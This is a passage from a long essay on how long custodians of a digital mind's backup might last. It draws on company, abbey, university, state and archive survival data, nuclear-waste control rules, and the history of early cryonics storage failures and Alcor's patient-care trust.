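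Other laboratories have offered much less. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported. The post was informal and gave no time period. If he meant a single drive, it has about an even chance of failing within 51 years at Backblaze's 2025 rate. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories.

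Anthropic's promise means that staff can't simply delete an old model to free up disk space, and that outsiders can hold the company to a public statement. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* judges the promise a good precedent but doubts that it helps the models directly. The promise has three large gaps as protection for a backup that must last for centuries.

Anthropic's commitment to keep the weights lasts only for "the lifetime of Anthropic". The company recently listed its shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, so it is now the kind of company that Daepp and colleagues studied. Their average figures give it a 3% chance of still reporting sales under its own name in 50 years. Its real chance is probably better, because companies that were large when they listed tended to last longer. It is also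 unclear whether that "lifetime" would continue if another company bought Anthropic. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could arrange now for someone else to take over the weights, which would be a much firmer commitment than trying to find a way when the time comes.

The company can also withdraw its promise to keep the weights while it is still in business. In 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its models' abilities ran too far ahead of safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A Future of Life Institute report found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company has much less reason to abandon a promise to keep weights, because pausing could make it lose its place in the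 market, while storing a few terabytes costs almost nothing, though it would have more reason if it had to store a petabyte with seven replicas.

The commitment doesn't specify how many copies of the weights to keep, so a client can't tell from it whether they are on one disk or in ten vaults. It also doesn't set a schedule for audits or create a fund to pay for the copies and audits.

### Kongo Gumi and the firms nobody remembers

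Some firms have lasted far longer than any stock exchange. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, traced its founding to 578. It went into liquidation in 2006, 1,428 years later, when the Takamatsu construction group bought its assets. A Takamatsu subsidiary still uses the name.

Daepp and colleagues mention Kongo Gumi as a possible problem for their result. They calculated that at a hazard of 10% a year, 4,500 of 100 million companies would last a century and none would last two. But in 2008 the Bank of Korea counted 5,586 firms more than 200 years old in 41 countries, 3,146 of them in Japan. Even with the longer ten-year half-life, Japan would have needed 3.3 billion firms in 1808 to have 3,146 left, or about a hundred for every inhabitant. So the hazard of modern American listed companies can't have applied to small Japanese family businesses over those two centuries.

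Concluding from the surviving firms that Japanese family firms are safe custodians would be survivorship bias, because it ignores the firms that closed. Suppose Japan had a million businesses in 1808, or about one for every thirty people, which is a guess. With a half-life of 24 years, 3,146 of them would remain in 2008, and a client who had picked one at random in 1808 would have had a 0.3% chance of picking a survivor. If there were only 100,000 businesses in 1808, the same number of survivors would imply a half-life of 40 years and a chance of about 3%.

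Advice drawn from old firms is also based only on survivors. People often credit these firms' survival to cautious finances, or to the custom of adopting a capable adult as heir when no son is suitable. Those explanations may be right, but if 80% of the surviving firms adopted heirs and 80% of the failed firms did too, the custom made no difference. Testing these explanations would require the records of the failed firms, and most of those records were lost when the firms closed.

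### Monasteries, universities and foundations

In *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (2010), Katja Rost and colleagues found that Benedictine monasteries in southern Germany and German-speaking Switzerland, including those that had closed, lasted almost 500 years on average. Only about a quarter broke up because abbots or monks had put their own interests first. An average of 500 years means about a 0.2% chance of closing each year and, if that chance were constant, a 67% chance of lasting 200 years. Abbeys have lasted better than companies, but their yearly chance of closing is still about 160 times what the worked target allows.

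The risk of closure wasn't constant, however. In 1802 and 1803 the Bavarian government closed almost every monastery in the country. A client who left something with a Bavarian abbey in 1550 could have expected to find it safe there in 1750, but one who did so in 1700 would almost certainly have lost the custodian by 1803, however well the monks behaved. Spreading copies over ten Bavarian abbeys would hardly have helped. In England, Henry VIII had closed all of the monasteries, more than 800 of them, between 1536 and 1540.

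Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, and 70 of them were universities. His count includes only survivors, so it doesn't show how many universities closed. Walter Rüegg reports in the third volume of *A History of the University in Europe* (2004) that Europe had 143 universities in 1789 and only 83 in 1815, which is a half-life of 33 years during the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars. France abolished all of its universities, including Paris, which had been teaching for about six centuries. Several of the closed universities have since reopened, Cologne after more than a hundred years, and now advertise their medieval founding dates. Reopening a university would not recover a backup that nobody kept while it was closed.

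Nobody seems to have followed a large group of charitable foundations for centuries in the same way. Some have failed, and others have lasted for centuries. Benjamin Franklin's funds for Boston and Philadelphia ran for the 200 years he had planned. The banker Jakob Fugger founded the Fuggerei, a housing estate for the poor in Augsburg, in 1521. Its tenants still pay 88 cents a year in rent and are asked to pray daily for him and his family.

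The closest historical parallel to a paused mind's custodian may be the chantry. In medieval England, a wealthy person could leave land or money to pay priests to say masses for his soul, often for ever. The beneficiary was dead, so he couldn't complain if the priests stopped. In 1547 Parliament abolished more than 2,000 chantries and chapels and gave their property to the Crown, because the new Protestant doctrine held that the masses did the dead no good. The endowments were sound and many of the priests were still doing their job, but general opinion had changed about whether the dead could benefit. A digital mind's custodian could easily face a similar change of opinion about the mind in its care.

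### Does age make a custodian safer?

The Lindy effect, which Nassim Taleb popularised in *Antifragile* (2012), is the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. If it holds for organisations, a client should look for the oldest custodian available.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a simple version of the argument in 1993. Suppose we come across an organisation at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%. If it is t years old, it will last at least another s years only if that share is less than t / (t + s). So

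chance of lasting another s years = t / (t + s).

For another 200 years, this gives the following:

| Age now | Chance of lasting another 200 years |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% |
| 100 years | 33% |
| 500 years | 71% |
| 1,400 years | 88% |
| 79,800 years | 99.75% |

On this formula, the hazard at age t is 1/t, so a company that has lasted 40 years should have half the hazard of one that has lasted 20. Daepp and colleagues found no such decline, but they measured age from a company's first appearance in the database, which weakens their test. A brewery that had traded for a century before it listed its shares counted as new, and mixing such firms with real newcomers would hide much of the effect of age.

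The two views are also easier to reconcile than they seem. Suppose a million firms start together, 99% with a half-life of ten years and 1% with a half-life of 100 years, and each firm's chance of closing in a given year stays constant.

| Years since the start | Fragile firms left | Sturdy firms left | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 | 10,000 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 967 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
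| 200 | 1 | 2,500 | 0.7% |

Old firms in this example are much safer than young ones because the fragile firms have dropped out, not because any firm became safer with age. A firm's age is therefore evidence that it was sturdy from the start, which is a good reason to prefer an old custodian to a new one. However, the hazard does not keep falling towards zero, but levels off at 0.7% a year once only the sturdy firms are left.

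An organisation's age is also evidence only about how it handles conditions like those it has already survived. The English abbeys had come through the Black Death and several civil wars, but their depositors could infer little from that about what a king in need of money would do. A client also has to check whether the service itself is old or only the organisation running it. A 700-year-old university that opens a vault for digital minds has no experience of keeping them, despite its centuries of teaching, and the vault could close like any other new department while the university survived.

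### Surviving without the original purpose

Organisations often outlive their original purpose. All Souls College in Oxford opened in 1438, partly as a chantry whose fellows were to pray for the dead, including those killed in the wars with France. When Parliament abolished the chantries, it exempted the Oxford and Cambridge colleges. All Souls dropped that duty, kept its endowment and is now a research college. Anyone studying how long institutions last would count it as a success, even though it failed the people it was meant to pray for.

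Sometimes an organisation loses its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt founded what is now the March of Dimes in 1938 to fight polio. Vaccines made that work largely unnecessary, and in 1958 the charity, which still had its staff and donors, turned to birth defects. Few people would object to that change, but a custodian of paused minds could drift in the same way. Once most of its minds had woken, a board with money and capable staff might look for something more useful to do than watching over the last few.

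A founder's written instructions offer limited protection, because courts can change them. Albert Barnes, an American collector who died in 1951, left his paintings to a foundation on the condition that they stay exactly as he had hung them in his gallery outside Philadelphia. The foundation ran short of money, and in 2004 a judge allowed it to move the collection into the city, where the new building copies the old arrangement of the rooms. Courts in England and the United States have a general power of this kind, called cy-près, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible". It lets a judge redirect a charity's money to a similar purpose when the original one becomes impossible or impractical. If keeping a digital mind's backup restorable became impractical, a judge might well accept a detailed biography and a public archive of the mind's writings as a similar purpose.

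Over centuries, even a small chance that a custodian's leaders will stop maintaining the backup matters. Suppose the custodian is as durable as a Benedictine abbey, with a 67% chance of lasting 200 years, and each new generation of leaders, arriving every 25 years, has a 5% chance of dropping the duty. The chance that all eight generations keep it is 66%, and the chance that the custodian also lasts the full 200 years is about 44%.

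One way to lower that 5% may be to serve people who can speak for themselves, as the Fuggerei does. Its tenants would lose a cheap home if the foundation gave up its work. The souls that chantries prayed for had no comparable defenders. A custodian that keeps only paused minds has to rely on the conscience of each new board, whereas one that also runs awake minds, or keeps backups for living clients who expect to need them, has people with a strong interest in keeping the vault open.

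## How long states last, and what becomes of their archives

States end, and some lose their archives long before they do. A client might still prefer a government as custodian, because it was governments that closed the Bavarian abbeys, the English chantries and the French universities. A state can also raise taxes to pay for storage, and no creditor can wind it up. Most states already run a national archive, whose job is to keep records for ever.

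### Do states become more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied how long 324 premodern states lasted, using a database called MOROS (Mortality of States). They compared the results with those for 291 polities in Seshat, an older historical database. The MOROS states date from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). In both databases, the yearly risk that a state would end rose over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Seshat was one of the sources for MOROS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the databases were independent.

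This is the opposite of the Lindy effect. As an invented example, suppose a state's hazard rises steadily from zero at its foundation to 1% a year at age 200, then stays there. The average state would last 186 years, close to the 201 years that Resilience cites from a separate study of historical crises.

| Age of the state when it accepts the backup | Chance of lasting another 200 years |
|---|---|
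| New | 37% |
| 100 years | 17% |
| 200 years or more | 14% |

An earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found no such ageing. Among 42 empires from before AD 600, an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200, according to Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*. Arbesman's average lifespan was about 220 years, which at a constant hazard gives a 40% chance of lasting 200. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper on the likely age of alien civilisations, fits a constant hazard to past human civilisations and gets an average of 336 years, which gives a 55% chance of lasting 200. It describes its list of civilisations as neither representative nor unbiased.

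Scheffer and colleagues had nearly eight times as many cases as Arbesman, but gaps in the historical record could also make the risk appear to rise. *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* points out that databases such as Seshat may favour long-lived states. A kingdom that fell after six years leaves few coins or inscriptions. If historians have missed many such kingdoms, young states will look safer than they were, and a constant risk will seem to rise with age. The evidence is too weak to justify choosing a young state over an old one.

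### What counts as an end

Luke Kemp, who compiled MOROS, used the start and end dates that historians commonly accept. He counted any major change in a state's form, function or independence as an end, including Rome's change from a republic to an empire and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. He left out city-states and thirty polities whose dates or status were too uncertain. Those thirty included Venice and the Papal States, which lasted for many centuries and left some of the richest archives in Europe.

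According to CSER, the Cambridge research centre that hosts MOROS, a stricter version of the data counts a state as ended only if it lost its independence for more than 25 years. Under that rule, Rome still counts as the same state after the republic ended.

Neither definition quite measures what a client needs to know, which is whether stored records will survive. In 1644 rebels took Beijing from the Ming dynasty, and the Qing drove the rebels out within weeks. Qing scholars then spent decades writing an official history of the Ming from the dynasty's own records, so a depositor's documents might have survived that change of rulers. They might also have been lost in a year when the state did not fall.

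A state can also lose the place where it keeps the backup long before the state itself ends. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, fitted the territory of fourteen empires to the equation

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − e^(αt))

Here x is the empire's area, t is the time since its peak (negative before it), r sets the speed of expansion, and α is the rate at which the administrative burden grows. The empire expands while the bracket is positive, before the peak, and shrinks once it turns negative. The curves fit well, but all fourteen empires had already declined, and the model has three adjustable numbers for each one. Roman and colleagues also smoothed out sudden losses, such as Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, which they considered probable quirks of record-keeping. But Brazil did declare independence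 in 1822, and a sudden loss of this kind is the greatest danger to a client whose vault is in an outlying province.

Scheffer thinks the causes of decline, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity, still operate in modern states (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*). That is plausible, but it doesn't tell us the hazard for a modern state, which has recognised borders and far larger revenues than earlier states had. More recent records are a better guide to that risk.

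### States since 1816

Half of the countries on an 1816 map no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's *State Death* (2007). That implies a half-life of about 190 years, or about a 0.36% chance of disappearing each year. At that rate, a state would have a 48% chance of lasting 200 years.

That figure is probably too favourable for the nineteenth century. Griffiths (2025), who helped build a new list of states from that period, says that older lists leave much of Africa, Asia and the Middle East blank. On the new list, the world had more states in 1825 than it has today, and European colonisers ended a great many of them. Some lasted only a few decades. According to Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization*, Herat existed from 1829 to 1863 and Dagestan from 1834 to 1859. Others, including Korea and Cambodia, disappeared and later came back.

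Since 1945, states have rarely disappeared. Zanzibar, South Yemen and East Germany merged with neighbours, North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam, and the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia broke up. That makes seven disappearances in roughly 12,000 state-years, or a risk of about 0.06% a year, though others might count differently. At that rate, a state has an 89% chance of lasting 200 years.

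Fazal attributes part of the improvement to a change in norms about conquest, and norms can change back. The period since 1945 also includes no nuclear war, which could end many states at once. A client might reasonably estimate a stable modern state's chance of survival at between 48% and 89%.

### Constitutions change faster

A state's promise can end while the state continues. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years. If the yearly risk of replacement were constant, a constitution would have about a 1 in 1,500 chance of lasting 200 years, and a country would go through about seven replacements in that time. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers, treats ambitious leaders as a main threat to constitutions and finds that wars and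 other crises also destabilise them.

A constitutional clause protecting a digital mind's backup would therefore be unlikely to last as long as the backup must. An ordinary law would be even weaker, because in most countries a simple majority can repeal it.

Archives often survive changes of regime. France founded its National Archives in 1790 and has since had more than a dozen constitutions, under kings, emperors and five republics. The archive still holds royal documents from the Middle Ages. Each new government, even one hostile to its predecessor, needed evidence of who owned what and who owed taxes.

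### Archives that outlived their states

Some archives survived because nobody touched them. When enemies of the Assyrian empire burned its capital, Nineveh, in 612 BC, the fire baked many of the clay tablets in the royal library. Excavators recovered more than 30,000 tablets and fragments in the nineteenth century. Nobody had been able to read the script for nearly 1,800 years when scholars deciphered it in the 1850s. The tablets had survived all that time, but they weren't restorable in the sense that a mind's backup must be, because nobody could read them.

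The Khmer empire, which ruled from Angkor until the fifteenth century, wrote most of its records on palm leaves. These are maintained storage, in the terms of the earlier sections, because scribes have to recopy them regularly in a tropical climate. The copying stopped after the empire declined, and none of the palm-leaf records survive. Historians work mainly from about 1,200 inscriptions that the Khmer carved in stone, a form of sealed storage.

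Other archives survived because someone wanted them. In late 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, began to destroy its files. Citizens occupied its offices to stop the shredding, and the state ended in October 1990. About 111 kilometres of files survived, along with some 16,000 sacks of torn paper. In 1991 united Germany passed a law that let people read what the Stasi had written about them. The victims had a strong personal interest in keeping these records, and probably no one would have as strong an interest in keeping a paused mind's backup.

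The Chinese imperial archives survived the fall of two dynasties but were nearly destroyed in peacetime because a museum was short of money. In 1921, nine years after the last emperor abdicated, the history museum in Beijing sold about 8,000 sacks of Ming and Qing documents to a paper dealer as waste paper. The scholar Luo Zhenyu happened to hear about the sale and bought most of them back before they could be pulped.

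### Archives lost by states that survived

The Public Record Office of Ireland opened in Dublin in the 1860s to bring the country's scattered records together. Its designers separated the store from the reading rooms to keep fire from spreading. In April 1922, opponents of the treaty with Britain occupied the Four Courts, the complex that contained the office, and kept explosives there. The new Irish government's army began shelling the complex on 28 June. Two days later an explosion and fire destroyed almost everything in the store, including records from seven centuries and most of the census returns from 1821 to 1851.

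The government won the civil war, and the Irish state has lasted for more than a century. The office had no second set of its records, because it had gathered the originals into one building and copying them by hand would have taken an enormous amount of work. Historians have since recovered part of the contents from transcripts and duplicates in other archives. A custodian could repair a mind's backup that way only if another complete replica existed.

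Archives can also lose records without a war. In July 1973, a fire at the National Personnel Records Center near St Louis destroyed 16 to 18 million files on people who had served in the American armed forces. The centre had no duplicates or microfilm of the files, and its storage areas had no sprinklers.

A more recent fire is closer to the worked case. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving them. The fire put 709 government services out of action, according to a later official count. It also destroyed the G-Drive, an online storage system where civil servants kept their working files. The G-Drive held 858 terabytes, and officials said it had no outside backup because its capacity was too large.

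That is slightly less than the one-petabyte backup in the worked example. Twenty of the 44-terabyte disks now in production would hold it, so the system's design and budget prevented a backup, not any physical limit. Officials said most other systems at the centre had backups. For the G-Drive, they could recover some documents from a separate system for approved papers and from staff members' own computers. South Korea was rich, stable and at peace, but this did not protect data it kept in one building.

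Korea's Joseon dynasty kept its official annals in four cities. During the Japanese invasion of 1592, three sets burned, and the fourth survived because local scholars carried it from Jeonju into the mountains. The court then printed new sets and stored them at remote mountain sites. Korea still has complete annals, although the dynasty ended in 1910.

### Why American regulators stop at 100 years

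Governments have had to judge their own durability when planning to bury radioactive waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency says active institutional controls, such as guarding, maintaining and monitoring a site, should continue for as long as practicable at disposal sites for spent nuclear fuel and other highly radioactive waste. But assessments of whether a site will contain the waste "shall not consider any contributions from active institutional controls for more than 100 years", under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2014).

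The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar rule for less radioactive waste. It requires the government landowner to control access, inspect the site and manage the money for its upkeep, but these controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years".

Neither rule is a prediction that the United States will end within a century. Under EPA guidance in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, agencies are to assume that active controls stop preventing leaks after 100 years, even though the federal government is committed to owning the sites for longer. The waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years, so the rock and the engineered barriers have to contain it without guards. When the EPA issued the rule in 1985, it wrote in the Federal Register that institutional controls "cannot be considered infallible".

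The 100-year limit also suits the less radioactive waste, because the two least hazardous classes decay to an acceptable level within that time, according to the NRC's explanation on FindLaw. The next class needs extra protection, such as burial at least five metres deep. The limit is also partly a judgement. In 1980 the NRC held four regional workshops with states, industry and public interest groups. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) says these workshops helped settle how long anyone could reasonably rely on government control.

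A hundred years is therefore a planning limit, and a client can't convert it into a chance of survival. But a client can still use the method to ask whether the backup would remain restorable if all upkeep stopped in year 100. A backup on disks almost certainly wouldn't, since even seven replicas would probably lose some of the data within another century, though a sealed copy might.

The comparison has one serious limit. A waste site becomes less dangerous over time even if everyone forgets it, but a forgotten backup is lost unless someone finds it, understands what it is and has a reason to restore it.

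### What the nuclear agencies do about forgetting

From 2011 to 2018, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran a project on preserving knowledge of nuclear waste sites across generations. Its final report, published in 2019, recommends using many methods together because any one of them may fail. It describes 35 methods, including national archives, markers, time capsules, education and international agreements. Some depend on each generation telling the next, while others leave a message for people who may have had no contact with the builders.

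The project also recommends two sets of documents in addition to the full archive:

- **A Key Information File.** This is a short summary for the general public, which says what the site contains and why it matters. Its writers should use a standard layout and distribute it widely, so that a reader in one country can recognise a file from another.
- **A Set of Essential Records.** This is a selection of technical documents that would let future specialists understand the site and decide what to do about it.

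The set is small because a complete archive can be too large for a stranger to use. The agency also wants the work to start while the site still has staff and funding. France's waste agency, Andra, already keeps detailed records of its closed site in Normandy on long-lasting paper, with one copy at the site and another in the National Archives.

A custodian could copy most of this. In the short file, the custodian would record that the backup contains a mind, whose mind it is, what it wanted done and who holds the replicas. The technical set would contain the instructions and descriptions needed to run the mind. But waste managers want everyone to know where the danger is, whereas a public map of the replicas would help thieves. A custodian might publish the mind's existence and the names of the responsible institutions, and keep the exact locations and the key holders' identities in a restricted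 version.

### What a state adds over 200 years

A national archive is useful mainly because, when a state ends, its successor normally takes over the archive's buildings, staff and contents, and has practical reasons to keep at least some of them. When a company closes, by contrast, a liquidator looks for assets to sell.

The table gives a rough estimate for one replica at one national archive. The rates for states and constitutions come from the figures above. The chance that each event ends the archive's custody is a guess, and so is the rate of loss from fire, neglect or a decision to clear out the vault.

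| Event | How often, per year | Chance that it ends custody | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state ends | 0.06% to 0.36% | 30% | 0.02% to 0.11% |
| The country adopts a new constitution | 3.6% | 2% | 0.07% |
| The archive loses or discards the backup | 0.1% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Total | | | 0.19% to 0.28% |

These totals give a 57% to 68% chance of keeping the backup for 200 years, well above the 0.7% to 33% for an ordinary listed company and close to the figure for a Benedictine abbey. But the hazard is still 150 to 220 times what the worked target allows for the custodian.

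On these guesses, the end of the state accounts for less than half of the risk. A second site in the same country could remove most of the risk from fire and raise the overall chance of survival to between 70% and 83%. Raising it further would require custodians under different governments, which is the reason for placing replicas in several countries.

A client should prefer depositing a replica in a national archive now to relying on a law that says the state will take over if a private custodian fails. Repealing the law would end that protection, while a replica already in the archive stays there until someone removes it. Suppose a company with a 33% chance of lasting holds one replica and a national archive with a 60% chance holds another. The chance that at least one remains is 73% if they fail independently, and somewhat less if the same war or revolution could end both.

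Existing archives would also need new rules before they could accept a mind's backup. The United States National Archives keeps only about 1% to 3% of the records the federal government creates. Many archives open their files to the public after a few decades, which would seriously harm someone whose memories were in the file. An archivist's duty is normally to preserve a record and let people read it, not to run it. The deposit agreement would have to close the backup to readers, protect it from later culls of the collection, and name someone with the authority and money to run it.

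## What happened to earlier custodians of people and of data

Since 1966, cryonics organisations have tried to preserve people who are legally dead by storing their bodies, or only their heads, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. They hope that later medicine can revive these people. Nobody has ever revived one, and Song and Dever say in *Brain Freeze* that nobody knows how.

This is the closest precedent for storing a digital mind, whether or not revival turns out to be possible, because the custodian has to care for an irreplaceable person for an unknown length of time.

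### One survivor out of seventeen

Perry's history (1992, last updated in 2014) counts 17 documented freezings through 1973. Only one of those people is still frozen. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of brain preservation* counts 22 people frozen up to 1975, three of whom were still frozen in 2020.

Perry thinks his dates are right to within a year or two. If so, about half of the 17 were gone within four years, so these custodians did much worse than the average listed company, with its half-life of ten. His case histories also show how each of the 16 losses happened:

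| What ended the storage | People |
|---|---|
| Relatives stopped paying or took the body back for burial | 7 |
| The operator let a capsule thaw after the relatives' money stopped | 4 |
| A capsule ran out of liquid nitrogen and nobody noticed in time | 3 |
| A capsule with no instruments failed repeatedly | 2 |

The sample is even smaller than it looks, because the nine people in the last three rows were in only three capsules, which two men looked after. The 16 losses therefore happened under a handful of custodians, all amateurs in a field that had just begun.

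Nearly all of the evidence also comes from inside cryonics. Perry worked for Alcor, now one of the largest cryonics organisations, from 1987 until he died in April 2026, according to Cryonics Society's *FutureNews*, and Alcor now stores his brain. His article opens with a note that most of the failures had nothing to do with Alcor. The sociologist Grant Shoffstall came from outside the field, but in *Failed Futures, Broken Promises, and the Prospect of Cybernetic Immortality* (2016) he thanks Perry and two other cryonicists for access to most of his material. Still, cryonicists have little reason to invent a record this bad, and Perry interviewed most of the people involved.

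### Chatsworth

Robert Nelson ran the Cryonics Society of California. By March 1969 he had three bodies on dry ice at a mortuary, and the mortician wanted them gone. Nelson had a capsule that already held another man, Louis Nisco. He and the mortician had it cut open, packed the three bodies in with Nisco, and had a welder seal it again. In May 1970 Nelson lowered the capsule into an underground vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles.

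Nelson later said in a court document that he had kept the capsule going for another year and a half after the relatives stopped paying. Perry concludes that he then quietly let the four people thaw, by about the end of 1971.

Nelson went on accepting people. In January 1972 he froze an eight-year-old girl, Genevieve de la Poterie, and later stored her in a capsule with two others. Its insulating vacuum needed frequent pumping, and nobody checked it often enough. Around the middle of 1974 the capsule turned out to have been without nitrogen for "a long interval". Nelson testified that he refilled it and maintained it for several more years. The three people inside had already thawed, but someone counting the nitrogen deliveries would have thought that all was well. A custodian's storage invoices likewise show only that somebody is paying for disks, not that the right data is on them.

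One capsule at Chatsworth was still working at the end. It held a six-year-old boy whom Nelson had frozen in 1974 and a man he had added in 1976. The boy's father had taken over its upkeep and dealt directly with the nitrogen supplier. This is only one case, but it was the only capsule in the vault that someone other than Nelson was looking after.

Nelson stopped storing the boy and the man in April 1979, which brought the number of people lost at Chatsworth to nine. When reporters found out about the vault, he said he had made bad decisions but done nothing criminal, and asked, "Who can guarantee that you're going to be suspended for 10 or 15 years?"

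Some of the families sued. The court found that Nelson had committed fraud and that he and the mortician had intentionally caused the families distress, and it ordered the two men to pay nearly a million dollars. The mortician's insurer paid $400,000. Nelson, who had little money and no insurance, paid his lawyers but none of the judgment. A client who relies on being able to sue a custodian should check that the custodian has assets a court could take. Even then, damages would go to the family and couldn't restore what the custodian had lost.

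### New York and New Jersey

The Cryonics Society of New York looked after its capsules reasonably well, in Perry's judgement. Its weakness was a contract that required relatives to buy the capsule and keep paying for storage. If they stopped, the society handed the body back to them. This protected the society from the kind of lawsuit Nelson faced, but it made continued storage depend on the relatives' willingness to pay.

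Andrew Mihok's relatives refused to pay after two weeks. Paul Hurst's son moved to Australia and no longer wanted to pay. Herman Greenberg's daughter Beverly was more determined. She was in her teens when he died, and she had his newly buried body dug up so that the society could freeze it. She later became the society's vice president. In November 1973 she died in the truck where she had been sleeping, a few feet from her father's capsule in the unheated building. None of her relatives wanted to continue, and they had him buried again.

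According to Timelines Wiki, the state health authorities told Curtis Henderson in 1974 to close the New York facility he ran. The three people still stored there went back to their families, who did not keep them frozen. Perry doesn't mention the order, but says that the children of Clara Dostal, one of the society's last patients, ended her storage because of the cost and the emotional burden. Both accounts could be true, since a family already struggling to pay is unlikely to look for a new facility.

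Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, moved his wife Ann from New York to a small vault in New Jersey, which Nelson had helped him set up. He looked after it himself for nine years. Her capsule had no gauges for temperature or nitrogen level, and for several years it was checked only every seven weeks, when the nitrogen had nearly run out. Ice from the filling pipes sealed the lid. In August 1978 someone broke the ice with a hammer or something similar, which made the vacuum jacket leak. The capsule failed again in about May 1979 and in July 1980, and DeBlasio gave up. Mike Darwin, a cryonics researcher who helped remove Ann and a woman stored with her, blamed the loss on a "lack of sense" rather than a lack of money.

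### How James Bedford stayed frozen

The surviving body is that of James Bedford, a psychology professor who died of cancer in January 1967. *Dear Dr. Bedford* (Darwin, 1991) reconstructs where the body had been kept. Darwin was at Alcor when he wrote it and had serviced the capsule himself.

| Period | Who kept the body | Why it moved |
|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | Nelson's society, for six days | The family took it away |
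| 1967 to about 1969 | Cryo-Care, a company in Phoenix | The company was leaving the business and the capsule leaked |
| About 1969 to 1976 | Galiso, which made and repaired cryogenic equipment | Its insurer threatened to withdraw cover |
| 1976 to 1977 | Trans Time, a cryonics company | The bills kept rising |
| 1977 to 1982 | His family, latterly in a rented storage unit | Cost and the labour of arranging deliveries |
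| Since 1982 | Alcor and a partner company, then Alcor alone | |

Every move carried a risk of thawing. In 1970 Galiso's technicians had to cut open the old capsule and weld Bedford into a new one, spraying him with liquid nitrogen as they worked. A probe on his chest reached −143 °C. In 1976 and 1977 his son Norman towed him across California on a rented trailer.

Bedford's other relatives fought the arrangement in court. He had left $100,000 for research into freezing, and by 1973 his wife and son had spent nearly $250,000 defending and maintaining his storage. By 1991 the money had long since run out, and Alcor director Jerry Leaf was personally paying most of the cost.

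Bedford was welded into his capsule, so for 21 years nobody could check whether any of this had worked. When Alcor opened it in May 1991, Darwin expected the worst, but he found the body intact, with some of the water ice from the first day still on it. The ice is good evidence that Bedford never warmed above 0 °C, but it can't show that he stayed near −196 °C, the temperature the custodians had undertaken to maintain.

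Perry's main lesson from the failures is that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after frozen people or pay for them, because they will fight hardest. Bedford's case does not fit this well. According to Darwin, neither Bedford's wife nor his son really believed that cryonics would work, but they kept him frozen because he had asked them to. Nelson, by contrast, was the president of a cryonics society. Loyalty seems to have mattered more than belief, but DeBlasio was loyal too, and his wife still did not stay frozen. With only one survivor, we can't tell how much loyalty, money and luck each contributed.

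### Payment in advance and a separate trust

Song and Dever write that families typically paid for a year or two and then stopped. Song, who later developed a rival method of preserving brains and is critical of the older organisations, credits them with fixing this. Alcor and others now require the whole sum when the person dies, usually from a life insurance policy. They invest it and pay for storage from the returns, as cemeteries already did to maintain graves.

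Advance payment creates a large fund, which brings its own dangers. By late 1991 Alcor's fund for patient care held close to a million dollars and was by far its largest asset. Alcor says its board saw a risk that anyone who sued any part of the organisation might win the patients' money, and that the board itself might be tempted to spend it in a bad year.

Alcor solved this by putting the money in a legally separate trust, which took almost eight years to complete. Lawyers struggled because the patients are legally dead and so can't be beneficiaries. Alcor became the beneficiary on their behalf. A digital mind that the law doesn't recognise as a person would face the same obstacle.

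The agreement that Alcor (1997) drew up, and made irrevocable in 1999, has several rules that a custodian of backups could copy:

- Creditors have no claim on the beneficiary's interest in the trust.
- All five trustees must have signed up to be frozen themselves, and at least three must have a relative, partner or similar companion in storage.
- No trustee may work for Alcor, and only one may sit on its board.
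- The trustees serve staggered five-year terms. Alcor's board can remove one early only by a unanimous vote, and no more than two in any twelve months.
- The trustees can refuse to reimburse an expense that they don't think was for patient care.
- They can spend investment income on research only if that income exceeds the year's storage costs by at least 30%.

The rule about relatives gives the stored people living defenders, which the dead in the English chantries lacked. The rule will be harder to follow as relatives die over the decades. The agreement already allows for temporary trustees when no suitable relative can be found.

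The separation is also incomplete. Alcor's board chooses the trustees, and although the trust guards the money, Alcor still decides where the patients are kept and how to look after them. In 2018 Alcor moved over $12 million into a second trust, which has its own tax status and should be better protected from lawsuits. But tax law requires three of that trust's five trustees to be directors of Alcor. The client of a digital custodian might do better to let the trustees hold a replica as well as the money, so that they could move the replica elsewhere if the custodian failed.

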